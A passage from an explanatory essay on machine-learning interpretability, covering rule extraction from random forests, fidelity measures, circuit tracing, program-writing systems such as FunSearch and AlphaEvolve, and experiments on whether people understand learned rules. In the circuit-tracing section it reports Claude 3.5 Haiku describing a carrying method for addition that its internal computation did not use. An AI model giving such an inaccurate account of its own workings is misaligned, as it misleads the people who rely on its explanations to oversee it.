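and it then averages over all the trees. If the conditions guarantee that an example ends up in a certain leaf, that leaf's probability is 1. If they rule the leaf out, it is 0. Otherwise, the program uses the share of matching training examples that reach the leaf. Suppose 60% of them reach a leaf where the chance of cancer is 0.9 and 40% reach one where it is 0.2. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

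A tree grown in this way until it matched the ensemble could have up to $2^d$ leaves for $d$ different tests. Van Assche and Blockeel therefore stopped splitting a node once all its training examples belonged to the same class. This makes the tree an approximation. They tried it on an artificial problem about trains and on predicting which chemicals cause cancer, with ensembles of 33 trees:

| Problem | Model | Accuracy | Nodes |
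|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | Single tree learned directly | 68.9% | 41 |
| Trains | Bagged trees | 71.5% | 1,529 |
| Trains | Tree extracted from them | 70.4% | 82 |
| Chemicals | Single tree learned directly | 61.1% | 30 |
| Chemicals | Bagged trees | 62.0% | 1,177 |
| Chemicals | Tree extracted from them | 63.1% | 80 |

On the trains, the extracted tree kept 58% of the ensemble's gain and was twice the size of the single tree, much like Domingos's rule sets. On the chemicals, it did slightly better than the ensemble itself, but the differences may be too small to mean anything. The sizes are also not quite comparable, because Van Assche and Blockeel pruned the single trees but not the extracted ones. With a random forest of only three trees, extraction hurt accuracy on the trains, and the extracted tree scored 65.4%.

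They wanted the tree to give insight into the ensemble's decisions, but they reported only its accuracy and size, not its fidelity, which is the relevant measure for that purpose. The results support using the tree as a model in its own right but are weaker evidence that it explains the ensemble.

### Extraction from forests in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods can produce much shorter rule sets. Liu and colleagues choose the best rules within a fixed size limit, and they can also shorten a rule by dropping its last conditions. From the 500 trees for household income, they extracted ten rules that fit on a page and have an R² of 0.50. These rules retain 81% of the ensemble's advantage over the small tree, though that tree had only four leaves, and a somewhat larger one would have been a fairer comparison. On another data set, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that.

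Each of these rules that applies adds a weighted amount to the prediction, so a reader has to add up the amounts, unlike with a decision list. Liu and colleagues suggest printing the rules as a scorecard. They chose the weights to fit the real incomes instead of the ensemble's predictions, so the scorecard is best seen as a new model built from parts of the ensemble.

Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, gives a more sobering result. He compared several ways of extracting rules from random forests on 23 data sets and included a single tree learned directly from the data. Macro-F1 is a score out of 1 that gives every class equal weight, however rare it is:

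| Model | Macro-F1 | Fidelity | Rules | Seconds to fit or extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.851 | – | – | – |
| RuleCOSI+ | 0.834 | 0.909 | 36 | 13 |
| RCProb | 0.828 | 0.916 | 20 | 13 |
| inTrees | 0.778 | 0.882 | 15 | 22 |
| Single tree | 0.828 | – | 28 | 0.01 |

RCProb is Obregon's own method, an extension of RuleCOSI+. It was no more accurate than the single tree, which took a hundredth of a second to learn. The forest was only slightly more accurate than the tree, and extracting rules from it lost nearly all of that advantage. Mooney and Califf's preference for learning rules directly still looks reasonable on data like these.

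RCProb's advantage over RuleCOSI+ is that it gives its rules more realistic probabilities. RuleCOSI+ assigned a probability of exactly 1 to over 70% of its rules. One of these predicted that freezing warts would work for patients aged 50 or under who were treated within about eight months. It was right for six of seven new patients. RCProb extracted the same rule with a probability of 0.956, which is still a little high but allows for some error.

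### Agreement for different reasons

Obregon's statistical tests also showed no significant difference in fidelity between RCProb and the single tree. The tree had learned from the data alone, yet it agreed with the forest about as often as rules made to imitate the forest did. Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if they work differently, so a fidelity of 92% is weak evidence that the rules describe how the forest works.

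Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, tested this more directly by comparing 12 methods on 67 real data sets and 11 simulations. They checked whether the extracted models made the same predictions as the forest and used the same attributes. Often a model did one but not the other. In one simulation, the answer depended on two of 20 attributes. RuleFit, which combines rules with weights, came closest to the forest's predictions but used noticeably different attributes. In simulations with simple additive effects, a linear formula reproduced the forest's predictions well but its choice of attributes poorly.

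Other methods had the opposite problem. One picks the most typical tree in the forest as the explanation. The chosen tree used attributes much as the forest did, but its numerical predictions were often far from the forest's. In a simulation where 92 of 100 attributes were irrelevant, the tree used all 92 and had 671 tests.

A user might prefer a method such as inTrees, which often left out the irrelevant attributes and so described the world better. But if the forest uses those attributes, rules that omit them make the forest look better than it is, and an auditor looking for an attribute that should not influence the decision could miss it.

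No method was best at everything. For classification, inTrees had the best average rank both for matching the forest and for accuracy. It had done poorly in Obregon's comparison, but Mairhöfer and colleagues limited the size of the models and used different data. Some methods also failed to run. One produced results for only 13 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes, and the official R archive had removed the packages for three of the 12 methods because nobody had fixed their errors.

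Rudin based her 2019 case against explaining opaque models on a similar point. She argued that an explanation which always agreed with the original model would make that model unnecessary, and that any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. The loan rules always agree with the forest, so the bank can discard the forest. In most other cases, the user has to decide which model to use for decisions. If it is the opaque one, the user can consult the rules for ideas about what to investigate, but cannot rely on them to predict what the model will do.

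### Algorithms inside neural networks

TREPAN needs a fixed list of attributes, which a network that reads text doesn't have. Much recent work therefore examines networks' internal values instead of treating the networks as oracles. For small networks, this can yield a program that can replace the network. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their system simplified each network, translated its internal states into whole numbers or bits, and searched for formulas that connected them. It produced working Python programs for 32 of the tasks.

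Nobody can extract readable rules from a whole language model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of language models with units that are easier to interpret, then traced how those units influence one another on a particular input. For one model, the modified version chose the same next word or word fragment as the original only about half the time. To study a single input, the researchers add corrections that make the two versions match, but the corrections remain unexplained, so the method gives only an approximate account of one answer.

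Such accounts can still be informative. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of units estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. So although it is easy to ask a language model for its rules, it may describe rules it doesn't use.

### Language models that write programs

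A language model can write a separate program that does the task, instead of explaining its own workings. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, searches for such programs. A language model proposes changes to a short program, another program scores the results, and the best versions go back to the language model for further changes. The language model has roughly the same role as adding literals in FOIDL, although it draws on what it has learned from other code.

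One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch wrote programs that constructed larger sets than any previously known. The mathematicians then read one of the programs, noticed an unexpected symmetry in the sets it built, and used that symmetry to narrow the search, which led to a further improvement. The Oxford chemists had benefited similarly from reading their drug rules.

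In 2025 Google DeepMind described a successor, AlphaEvolve, which can work on longer programs. It wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, which on average recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The engineers preferred the formula to a neural network trained for the same job because it performed better and they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. These were also among the reasons people gave for readable rules in the 1980s.

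Programs like these avoid the fidelity problem because they compute the answer themselves and have no earlier model to match. The language model that wrote the program may be completely opaque, but it plays no part once the program is running, so a person can judge the program by reading and testing it. This only works for tasks that a program of readable length can do well, and a language model can just as easily write 20,000 lines that no one will read.

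A language model could write a past-tense program like Mooney and Califf's, but the program would be little evidence of what can be learned from 1,390 verbs, because the model's training data would already have included nearly all of them. The program would also not explain how the model produces *forsook* in the middle of a sentence, since the model's weights produce that word without running the program.

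## Whether people understand learned rules better

Judging a program by reading it works only if people understand what they read. The researchers who worked on verbs in the 1990s did not test whether people understood their programs. Ling played his programs' answers to students but did not show them the rules. Mooney and Califf relied on counts of clauses and literals, and on their own opinion of one program.

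Later researchers did test readers, but they measured different things. Some asked people to predict a model's output. Others asked experts whether they would trust the rules, or tested whether people could do the task better after reading them. A format that improves one of these results can worsen another.

### Short programs that are hard to read

The number of clauses does not measure whether the reader knows the terms in them. FOIDL's seven clauses are short partly because `split` performs much of the computation, and they make little sense to someone who does not know what `split` means or what the cut does.

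Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested how much a program's length and names affect how well people understand it. They gave 78 cognitive science students, all with some experience of Prolog, four small programs that each defined a family relation called `p`. The students answered seven questions about each relation, such as whether `p` held between two people in a family tree, and suggested a suitable name for it.

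Some versions used a helper, `p1`, which means "parent". Without it, "great-grandparent" takes eight clauses, because each of the three links can be a father or a mother. With it, three are enough:

```
p(A,D) :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C), p1(C,D).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

The scores in this table are averages over both versions:

| Relation | Clauses without helper | Clauses with helper | Students who named it correctly | Average score out of 7 |
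|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 4.2 |

The students did best on the relation with the longest definition and worst on "ancestor", whose definition is recursive:

```
p(A,C) :- p1(A,C).
p(A,C) :- p1(A,B), p(B,C).
```

Here A is an ancestor of C if A is C's parent, or if A is the parent of some B who is an ancestor of C. To use the second clause, a reader has to apply the definition again, possibly several times, and a clause count does not reflect that. Everyone received the relations in the same order, with "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have lowered its score, although practice should have raised it.

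Shortening a program did not help much either. The helper cuts "great-grandparent" from 24 conditions to five, but the only sign of a benefit was a gain of about 1.6 points in the hardest settings, which may have been chance (p = 0.09).

Familiar names made a clearer difference. Some students saw programs that used the names `father` and `mother`, while others saw the same programs with `q1` and `q2` instead and two-letter codes for the people. The programs were equally long, but the students who saw familiar names understood them better. CIGOL's user had made the same kind of improvement by replacing `p39` with `adjacent`.

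Whether rules are ordered also affects how well people understand them. In 2016 Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared decision lists with decision sets, whose rules do not depend on their order. According to Muggleton and colleagues, people answered questions about the sets faster and more accurately, and were three times as accurate when describing a whole class in their own words. This supports Segal and Etzioni's objection to ordered rules such as FOIDL's. But an unordered version of FOIDL's rules may be much longer, and nobody has compared the two versions on verbs.

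### Predicting the model's answer

The same model can be written in several formats. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested four of them on inexperienced users: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and rules that compare a weighted sum of attributes with a threshold. The users answered questions most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which they also said they preferred.

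A decision table shows the answer for each combination of conditions, like the grid of income and debt for the bank's three trees. The two loan rules are shorter than that grid, but finding the right cell may be quicker than checking the rules. This advantage probably depends on having few attributes, because ten yes-or-no attributes need 1,024 cells unless some combinations can share one.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared rules with a non-logical alternative, simple formulas that give each attribute a weight. They trained one small network to tell good wines from poor ones and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, using six attributes for each. The 340 participants received a decision tree that imitated the network, a weighted formula that did the same, or a mixture of the two. Over 27,600 trials in total, they tried to predict the network's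 answer or to reverse it by changing one attribute.

Neither format was always better. The weights helped most with the wines, where the effects of the attributes largely add up, and the rules helped most with the mushrooms, where they do not. People found it harder to reverse an answer than to predict one. They also had more trouble using the rules from memory than with the rules in front of them, but this was not true of the weights. Earlier studies had disagreed about which format was better, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the results depend on the task and the data.

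This suggests that rules are not the only readable format, and not always the best one. It does not favour opaque models, since a formula with six weights is much simpler than a network with 211,600. Predicting was also harder in the experiment than it would be with FOIDL. Both explanations only approximated the network, so even a participant who followed the tree perfectly could be wrong.

### Finding faults

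In the late 1990s Michael Pazzani's group showed learned rules to the kind of specialist who might have to use them. The rules were for detecting early dementia from a patient's age, sex, education and answers to two standard memory tests. The group's program, FOCL, was a descendant of FOIL that produced decision lists. One of its lists began like this:

*If the patient has more than five years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, then the patient is normal.*

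Anyone can follow this rule, but a neurologist would find it absurd because it treats two signs of confusion as evidence of health. FOCL selects the later conditions in a rule using only the few patients who meet the earlier ones, and chance patterns like this are common in small groups.

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, prevented this by telling the program which way each attribute should count. More mistakes or greater age could then only be evidence of impairment, and more education only evidence against it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% with these constraints and 90.6% without them. They then printed 16 lists of each kind and asked two neurologists to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each one:

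| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation with wrong-way conditions | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation with number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Strength of correlation with number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The ratings depended more on whether the rules agreed with medical knowledge than on their length. All the lists were short, with between four and five conditions on average, so length had a little less chance to affect the ratings. The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, but the second knew nothing about it and reacted at least as strongly. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, a follow-up that the journal put online only in 2018, reports the same preference on a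 second medical problem.

People can understand a rule and still be unwilling to use it. The neurologists probably rejected the rule about the date because they understood it. The experiment is better evidence that experts can find faults in rules, in this case faults that barely affect accuracy. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed all the constraints, so that old age and mistakes could only count as signs of health, accuracy fell only to 88.1%.

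The constraints did not remove every odd rule. If no earlier rule applies, one of the improved lists classifies anybody with more than 17 years of education as normal, however badly they do on the memory tests. This may be one reason the second neurologist's average was still only 2.38.

People who can predict a model's answers well may still be poor at noticing its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Over several experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. All the models gave the same predictions, but they used either two or eight attributes and either showed or hid their weights. People who saw the weights of a two-attribute model predicted its answers best. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large errors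 on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

These participants corrected individual answers, and the models were weighted formulas. Michie and Hayes-Michie instead had in mind a specialist who reviews the rules before anyone uses them. The neurologists' ratings come closer to that, but there were only two neurologists, and nobody had planted known errors for them to find.

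Errors in readable programs can also escape experts. In the article by Muggleton and colleagues, the version of "grandfather" with the helper begins with this clause:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

This means that X is a parent of Y's father, so it includes Y's paternal grandmother and leaves out the maternal grandfather. The clause should have `father` first and `p1` second. If the students worked with the printed version, some of the 46 "incorrect" names they gave this relation may have been better than the official one. Trying the clause on a grandmother reveals the mistake within a minute, but the five authors apparently missed it.

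### Learning the task from the rules

Muggleton and colleagues also ran the first experiment designed to test Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires people to do better after studying what a program has learned than after studying the examples alone. They needed a task that people could not already do, so they disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented chemistry. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned the relation from a few positive and negative examples.

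They divided 43 students, again with a background in Prolog, into two groups. The first group studied the examples, tried to write down the rule, and answered seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The second group did an unrelated task before seeing the rules. Only one of the 22 students in the first group found the correct rule, and the scores leave that student out:

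| Group | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| First group, after the examples | 1.76 |
| First group, after the rules | 5.24 |
| Second group, after the rules | 4.33 |

The second group's result shows that practice alone does not explain the improvement, but the size of the gain may be misleading. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no questions about whether the relation held between two things, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points. The students' score of 1.76 suggests that many did not guess, and some of the later gain may have come from greater confidence.

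It is also unclear how much the students learned. Muggleton and colleagues defined comprehensibility as the ability to use a program "without further sight" of it, but in their family experiment the program appeared again with the first question. Someone can follow four clauses on a screen without remembering them afterwards. The experiment shows that readable rules can teach people a concept that a program has learned and that they could not find in the examples, but it does not compare rules with any other explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 article on automated research, nevertheless makes the ultra-strong criterion a central goal, because the criterion makes the quality of an explanation measurable.

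Two years later, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, found that learned rules can make people worse at a task. Its first experiments taught noughts and crosses to university students, schoolchildren and people recruited online. The explanations had no consistent effect. Most adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed the children.

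Ai and colleagues then disguised the game. In the new version, players occupy territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice. A program learned how to win in one, two or three moves. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories in a winning combination and the third is still empty. The two-move rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one of them. The three-move rule is to first make a single pair, so that the opponent has to block it and you are left in a position where the two-move rule works.

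From 90 people recruited online, they selected 58 who had scored neither very well nor very badly at the start. All 58 practised and learned which moves were right. Half of them also received explanations in words and pictures, based on the learned rules:

| Winning position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | No clear difference |
| Two moves | Better than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
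| Three moves | Worse than before the explanations (p = 0.005) |

A further test with students was too small to settle anything, with seven people in one group and two in the other.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if it is simple enough to learn and if using it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. For winning in one move, the rule amounts to looking for a move that wins, which people would do anyway. To measure how hard a rule is to learn, they count the programs of the same size that a learner might have to consider:

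$$B = m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clauses, $m$ the number of patterns a clause can follow, $p$ the number of available predicates and $j$ the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the island game, $m$ is 4 and both $p$ and $j$ are 2, so each clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Two clauses give about a thousand programs, four about a million, and the seven in the full three-move rule 34 billion.

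They estimated that people recruited online could cope with two clauses and the students with four. But these limits came from the strategies that participants in the same experiment wrote down, so the results could hardly contradict them. The formula also treats people as if they had to search for the rule, although the explanation had just given it to them. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this account of its cause. People may instead have remembered only part of the three-move rule and applied that part in the wrong positions.

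FOIDL's verb program also has seven clauses, but the limit does not apply directly to it. The players had to choose their moves from memory, while a person who wants to know what the program does with *murmur* can look at the page, so a program can be easy to consult even if it has too many clauses to learn.

Teaching a strategy in stages may help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people understood more when they learned the concepts in order of increasing complexity, and that some rediscovered the method of dividing a problem into smaller ones. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2018 article, found that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing informative examples.

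### Large rule sets and Lipton's objection

All these experiments used small models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that rules and trees are not automatically easy to understand. He asked whether a person could work through the whole model in a reasonable time. By that standard, a very long rule list or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

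Two models from the 1980s support his view. A patient reader can check all sixteen weights that Rumelhart and McClelland's toy network used for its rule and its exception, but few people would check the 551 conditions in AQ15's rules for tumours.

Recent work on rule learners supports him too. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods that add up the effects of many rules, on five data sets. Each rule is readable, but several can apply to the same case and push the prediction in opposite directions. For example, one rule might add 20 points to a loan applicant's score for an income above 30, another might add 10 for an income above 50, and a third might take off 25 for an income above 40 with a debt above 10. A reader can't tell from any one of these rules whether a higher income helps. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) finds that well-known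 programs also learn sets in which two rules give different answers for the same case. Neither study tested readers, so how much these flaws confuse people is still unknown.

The simplest reply to Lipton's point is to keep the model small, since the point does not count against a list of seven rules. This works when a short model is accurate enough, as with English verbs, but not with the tumours, where keeping one rule per location lowered AQ15's accuracy by ten points.

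Another reply is that people seldom need the whole model at once. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) reports that the difficulty of a question about a tree depended most on how far down the tree the reader had to go to answer it. A huge tree can therefore be easy to use for one case. But this does not help someone looking for faults in advance. And when a model adds rules together, even a single prediction may involve many of them.

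Better organisation can also make a large model manageable, as it did for Shapiro's chess program, whose small trees used concepts that players recognise. The family experiment suggests that recognition matters more than brevity. Familiar names helped the students, whereas the helper `p1` made the definition of "great-grandparent" much shorter but hardly easier to understand.

Finally, a person can search a large rule set. A physician who doubts that age should matter for some tumour can check only the rules that mention age, or have a program look for rules that contradict one another. A large network has no such list, because the effect of age is spread over many weights. Searching only helps people who already know what to look for, and none of these experiments tested how well they search.
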